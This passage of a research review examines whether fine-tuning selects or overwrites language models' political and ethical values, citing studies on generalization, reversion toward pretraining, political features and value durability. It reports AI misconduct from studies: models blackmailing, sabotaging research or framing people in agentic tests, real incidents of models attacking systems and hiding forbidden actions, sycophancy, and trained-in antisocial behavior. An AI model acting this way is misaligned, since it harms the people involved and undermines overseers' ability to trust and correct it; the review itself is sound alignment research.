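The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behavior spreads, and $\alpha$ is a constant for each pair of subjects. Common ways of restraining training, such as a lower LoRA rank, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned about the original subject.

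Training only some of the model's layers did change the slope. For medicine and home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If $\alpha$ were zero in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 90% of the time with the higher slope and 77% with the lower one.

The common line supports selection, because models from different companies seem to have learned similar links between subjects. But the choice of layers also affected the result, which is a reason for caution. If fine-tuning only selected among speakers the model had already learned, the link between a speaker's traits should not depend much on which layers were trained. Training the last layers apparently teaches a habit more limited to the trained subject, which is closer to overwriting. The result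 also varied with the trait. Sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) was about as frequent on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained.

Zhao and colleagues found that how far a trained behavior spreads also depends on the role the model has during training. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviors, two starting models and 15 standing instructions. One behavior was mentioning goblins. Models that learned this under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" also did it under other instructions. When a model learned it in a more unusual role, the habit often stayed limited to that role.

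Researchers measured how much each role changed the model's internal activity before training, compared with having no instruction. They correlated this change with narrowness, which is the rate of the trained behavior in its own role minus the average rate in other roles. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen3 model and 0.59 for a Llama model. They also trained a model to respond more like its default character when given a playful role. Sycophancy learned in that role afterwards had a narrowness of 5.6 points, down from 26.

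Zhao and colleagues propose that all of a model's roles share one default character, so changing that character changes them all. The roles may therefore be less independent than the mixture formula suggests. None of the four behaviors they studied was political, but a developer could test the idea on political views by training one copy of a model on conservative answers given as a newspaper columnist, and another on the same answers given as the ordinary assistant. The lean might stay with the columnist in the first copy, but would be more likely to affect everything in the second.

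### Going back toward pretraining

The third prediction is about the return of old behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models return toward their pretraining more easily than they move away from it, a tendency they called elasticity.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one given a probability of one eighth takes three, so better prediction means shorter files. A model has limited capacity, so when it must compress a huge collection of text and a small one together, it saves the most space by fitting the huge one well.

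Now suppose someone adds a little new training data. The model's fit to both older collections gets worse, and Ji and colleagues derive how the damage is divided:

$$\frac{\text{rate of damage to the alignment data}}{\text{rate of damage to the pretraining data}} \;\sim\; \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

The bars stand for the size of each collection, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. For Olmo 3, the ratio is about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the two collections to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further.

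The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data at once. In practice, developers train on one collection after another, and the last often has a large influence, as it did with Waight and colleagues' news articles. The derivation therefore gives reason to expect elasticity but doesn't prove it.

In one of their two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models and saved three versions along the way. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as targets, so part of the difference may come from one set being easier to predict.

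In the other experiment, models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had trained on more good examples got worse faster at first, then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

A simpler process could explain some of this. The least probable tokens have the most influence in supervised fine-tuning, and unsafe answers are least probable in a model with a lot of safety training. Such a model would change quickly at first even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. That doesn't explain why, as Ji and colleagues report, the models with more good training also ended up worse than the others. But the second dataset taught bad behavior directly, so the experiment can't fully separate returning to old behavior from learning new behavior.

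Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided this problem by using harmless data. They started with 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers and chose 3,000 at a time by gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's weights. They then measured how far each retrained model's output was from that of the base model and from that of the original chat model:

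| Model | Examples used | Distance from base model | Distance from chat model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

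Training on examples with large gradients moved both models closer to their base versions and made them easier to trick into harmful answers, although nothing in the data was harmful. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments that fine-tuning can return a model toward its base version. Still, many of these examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones chat models tend to give, so the models may partly have moved toward a format that base models also use. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the examples reversed the earlier changes to the weights. They found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

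Elasticity also may not reliably predict how fine-tuning affects political views. The refusals that returned in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 came from DeepSeek's later training rather than from Llama's pretraining. In Graf and colleagues' small models, ordinary chat training removed most of a preference for Boeing that pretraining had created. Old behavior can persist unseen, but the behavior that returns need not be the oldest. A return is also compatible with overwriting if training only partly overwrote the old view.

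### Political features inside models

Researchers have also looked for politics directly in models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared the 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to separate the features the models share from those only one has. One feature found only in Qwen3 was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

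Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it produce propaganda, and turning it down made it answer more truthfully. As the feature was turned up, the answers' rated agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions rose steadily, and the answers stayed coherent. Transferring the feature to Llama had almost no effect. Qwen began writing about the party even when the prompts were about other countries, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

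Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. The tool found the Chinese feature in all five training runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three.

If a model can switch between outlooks, one would expect a single feature to control a whole set of positions, as this one does. But the paper makes no claim about where the feature came from. It could have formed in pretraining, from Chinese state media, or in post-training, from examples written to satisfy the censors. Looking for the same feature in Qwen3's base model would help to determine which. If the feature is already there and has the same effect, post-training probably selected it.

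Language models seem to represent American partisanship in a similar way. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1's activity that separates the two parties. Strengthening or removing that direction while the model wrote shifted its output. Tam studied the chat version of the model, so this work doesn't show when the direction formed either. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* found that prompts moved models' economic and social scores together. This would be expected if the models' politics depended on a few such directions, but the paper warns that behavior alone cannot identify the mechanism.

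### The traces that narrow training leaves

Fine-tuning can also add something new to a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They trained 20 of them on false facts, for example about baking. The other 13, which include some that give risky financial advice, came from other researchers. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens.

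That difference revealed what the training was about. Adding it to the model's activity made a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produce text about stocks or cake. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues interpret the traces as overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model lowers its loss by favoring that subject regardless of the input. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left almost none.

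A constant lean toward baking could come from strengthening a concept the model already had, so the traces fit both accounts. The false facts are clearer evidence that fine-tuning can write in new content, because pretraining had presumably not taught the models these invented claims. Some of the claims were about abortion in Kansas, which shows that fine-tuning can add politically relevant content as well as change which side a model takes.

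The traces also affect how much the other experiments can show, because most partisan datasets are narrow in the same way. Models trained on them may have an exaggerated, constant lean toward politics that a company's broader post-training would not produce. This objection applies less to Chen and colleagues' mixture, which shifted the model's views even though only 2% of the examples were partisan.

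### What would separate the accounts

Selection explains more of the evidence on political stance than overwriting does. Fine-tuning a model only on economics would have no reason to change its answers about crime or food unless the model had already learned that certain opinions and tastes go together. The experiment with requested and unrequested insecure code also shows that what an example implies about the speaker can matter more than its content. Overwriting better describes how models learn new facts, and perhaps narrow habits like writing insecure code.

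The amount of data needed is weaker evidence than it seems about whether fine-tuning writes new views or selects learned ones. If a model stores its politics as a position along one left-right direction, a hundred examples could move that position and change its answers on every topic. This could count as selecting a conservative speaker or as overwriting the model's own position, and the existing experiments would look the same either way.

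To test whether fine-tuning writes new views or selects learned ones, researchers could pretrain two small models, one on text from across the political spectrum and one on the same text without the conservative writing, then fine-tune both on 100 conservative answers about taxes. If fine-tuning selects learned views, the first model should also become conservative on crime and immigration, while the second should learn little beyond the tax answers. If both changed equally on every topic, the fine-tuning data would have to supply more of the new views than the selection account allows.

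## Does cheap change show that a model's values are shallow?

Whether fine-tuning selects views a model has already learned or writes new ones, a few thousand examples can reverse its politics. It is tempting to conclude that models hold none of their values firmly, including ones that most people would want an AI to have, such as honesty or a dislike of cruelty. Written out in steps, the argument is:

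1. A small dataset can change a model's political values.
2. If a value is that easy to change, the model never held it deeply.
3. Models hold the other values they absorbed from human text in the same way.
4. Nobody can therefore rely on any value that a model absorbed from human text.

The conclusion follows only if a value has to be deep to be reliable, and the word "deep" causes much of the trouble.

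### Changed answers and changed conduct

The best evidence that small datasets change political values comes from studies that trained copies of one model in opposite directions. Rozado's left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 recommended different policies when they wrote freely, so the training affected more than their quiz answers.

But a policy recommendation is still a statement of opinion, and models don't always act on the values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models to state their value preferences, then had them choose actions in particular social and cultural settings. The choices matched the stated values poorly, and the gap varied by value, culture and topic.

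*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in dialogue that models wrote themselves. Its test covers 4,941 scenarios, with separate tasks in which a model states its values, reasons about the situation and writes the dialogue. The mismatch persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved it more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

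If an ordinary model's stated values are a poor guide to how it acts, then a change in those stated values is also a poor guide to a change in how it acts. Even two ways of asking for an opinion can produce different answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, models' multiple-choice positions correlated at 0.58 with their positions in open text, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

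Some apparent changes in a model's views may only be changes in its willingness to state them. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, both retrained copies supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. The paper suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions. Every training example gave a definite answer to an opinionated question, whereas the original model tended to deny having personal beliefs. If so, a difference in scores before and after training would not show that the model's values had changed.

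This objection limits the claim about political values but doesn't refute it. Fine-tuning seems to change the kind of behavior in the training examples. Weeber and colleagues' right-trained models were trained only on which statements to agree with, and they still wrote left-leaning texts, while models trained on full conservative answers wrote conservative ones. A questionnaire could also miss a change, since a model might give the same answers as before but treat people differently.

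Studies of partisan fine-tuning have mostly measured what the retrained models write. A more demanding test would be to give a left-trained copy and a right-trained copy the same job, such as shortlisting grant applications from charities with different politics, and compare their choices. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is well supported for chatbots but less certain for AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

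### Easy to change and likely to change

The idea that easily changed values were never deeply held comes from how we judge people. Someone who gives up a lifelong opposition to the death penalty after reading one pamphlet probably hadn't thought about it much.

Fine-tuning is closer to brain surgery than to the pamphlet, however, because an algorithm works out how to adjust each trainable weight to make the desired answer more probable, then makes the adjustment. If a surgeon could change a patient's politics with one small cut, that would demonstrate great skill, but it wouldn't show that the patient had held those politics lightly.

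Calling a value "deeply held" can mean that it takes a lot of training to change, that it affects a wide range of behavior, or that it comes back after someone trains it away. GPT-3.5's left lean affected its answers on all six topics that Chen and colleagues tested, but fine-tuning on about 1,000 answers on a single topic reversed it, so the lean was deep by the second standard and shallow by the first. Its breadth may even have made it easier to reverse, if the model's opinions were so closely linked that changing a few of them changed the rest.

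Most users never retrain a model, so they need to know whether its positions are stable without retraining. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the pattern of answers is always the same and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between support and opposition.

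The large models that Moore and colleagues tested were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions about American controversies. Röttger and colleagues found less consistency with the Political Compass Test. Model size may be part of the reason, because most of the smaller models that Moore and colleagues tested were sensitive to the order of the options.

A model whose answers are stable under neutral rewording may still change them depending on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using prompts with one side's vocabulary or assumptions and then the other's. It also found that telling a model the user's ideology shifted its answers. The paper warns that when a question contains a political assumption, a changed answer may partly reflect how the model responds to that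 assumption rather than a new position.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* concludes that scores obtained through prompts describe an interaction with the model more than a fixed property of it. That is a fair reading of the scores, but it doesn't show that the model has no values. People also adjust their opinions to the company they are in, and we don't usually take this as proof that they have no opinions.

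Companies often fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to values, which also weakens the distinction between ordinary use and retraining. Kamal and colleagues expected LoRA not to affect a model's politics because it changes so little of the model, but training on neutral text shifted the scores. When they trained on one of the neutral datasets, summaries of scientific papers, from three different random starting points, the three copies got similar scores. This suggests that the shift was a repeatable effect of the data. A company could change its model's measured politics in this way without considering politics at all.

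Further training can similarly weaken an ethical value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had learned compassion for animals during midtraining. Training them further on examples of helpfulness lowered their compassion scores to well below those of a base model that had never received the compassion training. The difference was 1.12 in Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large.

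Training on programming examples left the scores about level with the base model's. If the midtraining had raised compassion above that level, the programming examples also removed most of the gain.

The paper suggests that the value may be suppressed rather than destroyed. Training a model to satisfy users can discourage it from mentioning harm to animals when nobody asked about it, particularly harm that most people accept. The effect on users is much the same either way, but a suppressed value should be easier to restore than a destroyed one.

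If a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's value, that is good evidence that the value won't survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, and some evidence that careless retraining can damage it. It is poor evidence that the model doesn't have the value now.

### Disputed values and shared ones

There is no obvious reason why a model should hold its political values differently from its ethical ones. The same training process produces both, and both are in the same weights. The pretraining objective has no term that distinguishes a sentence about taxes from one about theft.

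But the training text on political questions does differ from the text on cruelty. Human writing contains millions of sincere arguments for and against immigration. It also describes many thieves and torturers, but few writers recommend theft or torture, and most stories that include them make the author's disapproval clear. A model trained on this text has learned two respectable positions on immigration and could plausibly adopt either, whereas the defenses of cruelty it has learned come mostly from villains. Political views may therefore be unusually easy to change, in which case studying them would reveal little about other values.

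Moore and colleagues provide some support for this. They distinguish controversial topics, such as euthanasia, from uncontroversial ones, such as murder. GPT-4 sorted the topics, and human annotators broadly agreed with its labels. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, Llama 3 by more than a factor of two and GPT-4o by only about 17%.

Base models were about equally consistent across topics, which complicates the explanation that agreement in the pretraining text made some values firmer. Base models have had no other training, so they should show that effect most clearly. Instead, it was the post-trained models that, like the human participants, were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. Post-training may therefore have created the difference, perhaps by teaching models to be cautious about controversial topics.

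The measure could also overstate how firm the base models' values are. They would get a perfect score of 0 if they gave "support" and "oppose" a probability of 50% each on every question, which is consistent but hardly shows a firm value. Moore and colleagues also didn't retrain any models, so they tested how steady a value is, not how easily someone could remove it.

Experiments suggest that fine-tuning easily overrides shared norms. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned leading models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items changed the models' behavior on other tests, making it resemble that of antisocial people in the team's study of 318 volunteers.

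One of those tests bears directly on shared values. Many moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five, set two reasonable principles against each other. Lulla and colleagues also used dilemmas in which the harm is wrong whether judged by duties or by consequences. An invented example is killing a witness to avoid a parking fine. The original models endorsed such harms 22.3% of the time, and the retrained ones 44.3%.

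The original rate is surprisingly high. Either the norm was already weak, or some of the dilemmas were less clear than the researchers intended. The retrained models still rejected more than half of the harms, so the training weakened the norm without reversing it. Even so, weakening it took only 36 items, fewer than the 100 answers that shifted Llama 2's politics. Emergent misalignment is similar evidence, since training on flawed code was enough to make a model argue for enslaving humans.

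The selection account offers a reason why agreement among human writers gives so little protection. Suppose that one of the speakers in a model's mixture is cruel and has a share $w$ of it. If the cruel speaker is $r$ times as likely as the others to give each training answer, the number of examples needed to raise that share to one half is

$$n = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{1-w}{w}\right)}{\log r}$$

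With $r = 2$, a speaker who starts with 30% of the mixture needs two examples, one who starts with 0.1% needs ten, and one who starts with a millionth needs 20. The number of examples grows only logarithmically as a view gets rarer. Cruel answers may also identify a cruel speaker more clearly than conservative answers identify a conservative one, which would make $r$ larger and $n$ smaller. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a view can be very rare in human writing and still take few examples to bring out.

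Shared norms have an advantage over political views because developers train for them on purpose. But in Bach and colleagues' experiment, harmless examples made models easier to trick, which suggests that this training can wear off too.

Some traits persist when developers try to remove them. For example, Gemini's tendency to blackmail remained after Google DeepMind deleted the suspect training examples. Replacing the answers with another model's removed that tendency, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that it had less effect on Gemini's tendency to express negative emotion. They suggest that the requests in the replacement data may have had too little to do with emotion to change this second tendency.

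This shows that models don't hold all their traits in quite the same way. It doesn't show that any trait can withstand deliberate retraining, because leaving out bad examples is a much weaker intervention than training on good ones.

### Training meant to last

Political fine-tuning studies rarely try to make a new value durable. Anthropic has tried, with values that it wants Claude to keep in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which the model works as an agent in a fictional company and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then compared several kinds of further training:

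| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as the larger set |

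Training on examples of good behavior alone had little effect, even though each example showed a model turning down an opportunity much like those in the test. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers instructed Claude to think carefully about ethics while it wrote the answers, then removed the instruction before training on the answers.

The advice examples are more interesting because they are so unlike the test. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The model advises the user but doesn't face that choice or take any action itself. Most of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the data, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

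A lower rate on one test could just mean that the model had learned that test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk of training on dilemmas that resemble the test. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

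Training on documents also helped. In one experiment, training a base model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they weren't about blackmail.

The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction. We can't tell from this whether the values would last through training on 1,000 examples from someone who doesn't share them. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model gave different answers when asked what it thinks and what Claude thinks, which they take as a sign that it had not fully adopted the character.

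In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a more recent and less encouraging assessment from the same company, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions actual incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

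The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, showing the model good behavior, generalized poorly, though other methods did better. Their controlled experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, while Lindsey was describing the company's situation in December 2026, when the models were much more capable. Methods that worked on older models may have become less effective, or may have covered only some of the situations in which newer models work. A value can be narrow even when its developer has tried hard to make it broad.

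*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests an explanation for this narrowness. A model might learn in pretraining to associate compassion with being unprofessional. Fine-tuning could then teach it to express compassion in a chat without removing that association, so the model might still drop the compassion when doing serious work. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Anthropic's experience with Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues attribute that model's blackmail mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which left it to fall back on its pretraining when it worked as an agent.

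Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were supposed to behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The number of fine-tuning examples therefore doesn't fully measure how hard a value is to change.

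The most direct evidence on resistance comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating in programming.

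They then trained the improved model and the ordinary one to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The improved model's behavior deteriorated less. Good values can therefore offer some resistance to bad training, which we wouldn't expect if easily changed values were always shallow. But the improved model still got worse, and the researchers say they need more work to find out what caused the resistance. The bad training was also narrow. Someone determined to remove the model's honesty could train directly against honesty until it was gone.

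### Good values in someone else's hands

Some people hope that training on human writing will make AI safe, or at least safer, because models will pick up people's values along with their knowledge. The hope has a reasonable basis. According to a summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behavior seems to be the default result of training, and the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

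"Human-like" covers many kinds of character, though, and pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which AIs turn on people. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on these stories when it resorted to blackmail, and they found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Developers therefore still have to choose a good character and make it last.

Suppose they succeed, and a company releases a model with excellent values. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain a copy on different values. If it keeps the weights private, the model's values depend on the company itself, on its security against theft, and on what it lets customers train. Even if the original model's values are sincere and stable, we can't infer a retrained copy's values from them.

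The fact that fine-tuning can easily change a model's values therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that those values are shallow. People can rely on a model's learned values to some extent while its weights stay unchanged, or while whoever retrains it wants to keep those values and checks for damage, but the values don't protect against someone who has the weights and wants to change them. Whether a model's values make it safe depends partly on who controls that particular copy.

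Brief fine-tuning can also improve a model's behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in a model, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics card. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on larger models, and they did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents were looking for methods that raised a score, and a malicious user could presumably have them look for methods that lower it.

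Making good values harder to remove would help against such users, but it could also make bad values harder to remove. Perplexity and Microsoft could undo much of R1's censorship only because the model's behavior was changeable. If developers found a way to make a model's values permanent, any mistakes in those values would be permanent too, and a government could use the same method to protect its propaganda. Jagadeesh and colleagues reward openness to human correction, among other traits, and found that recent models are still relatively weak at it.
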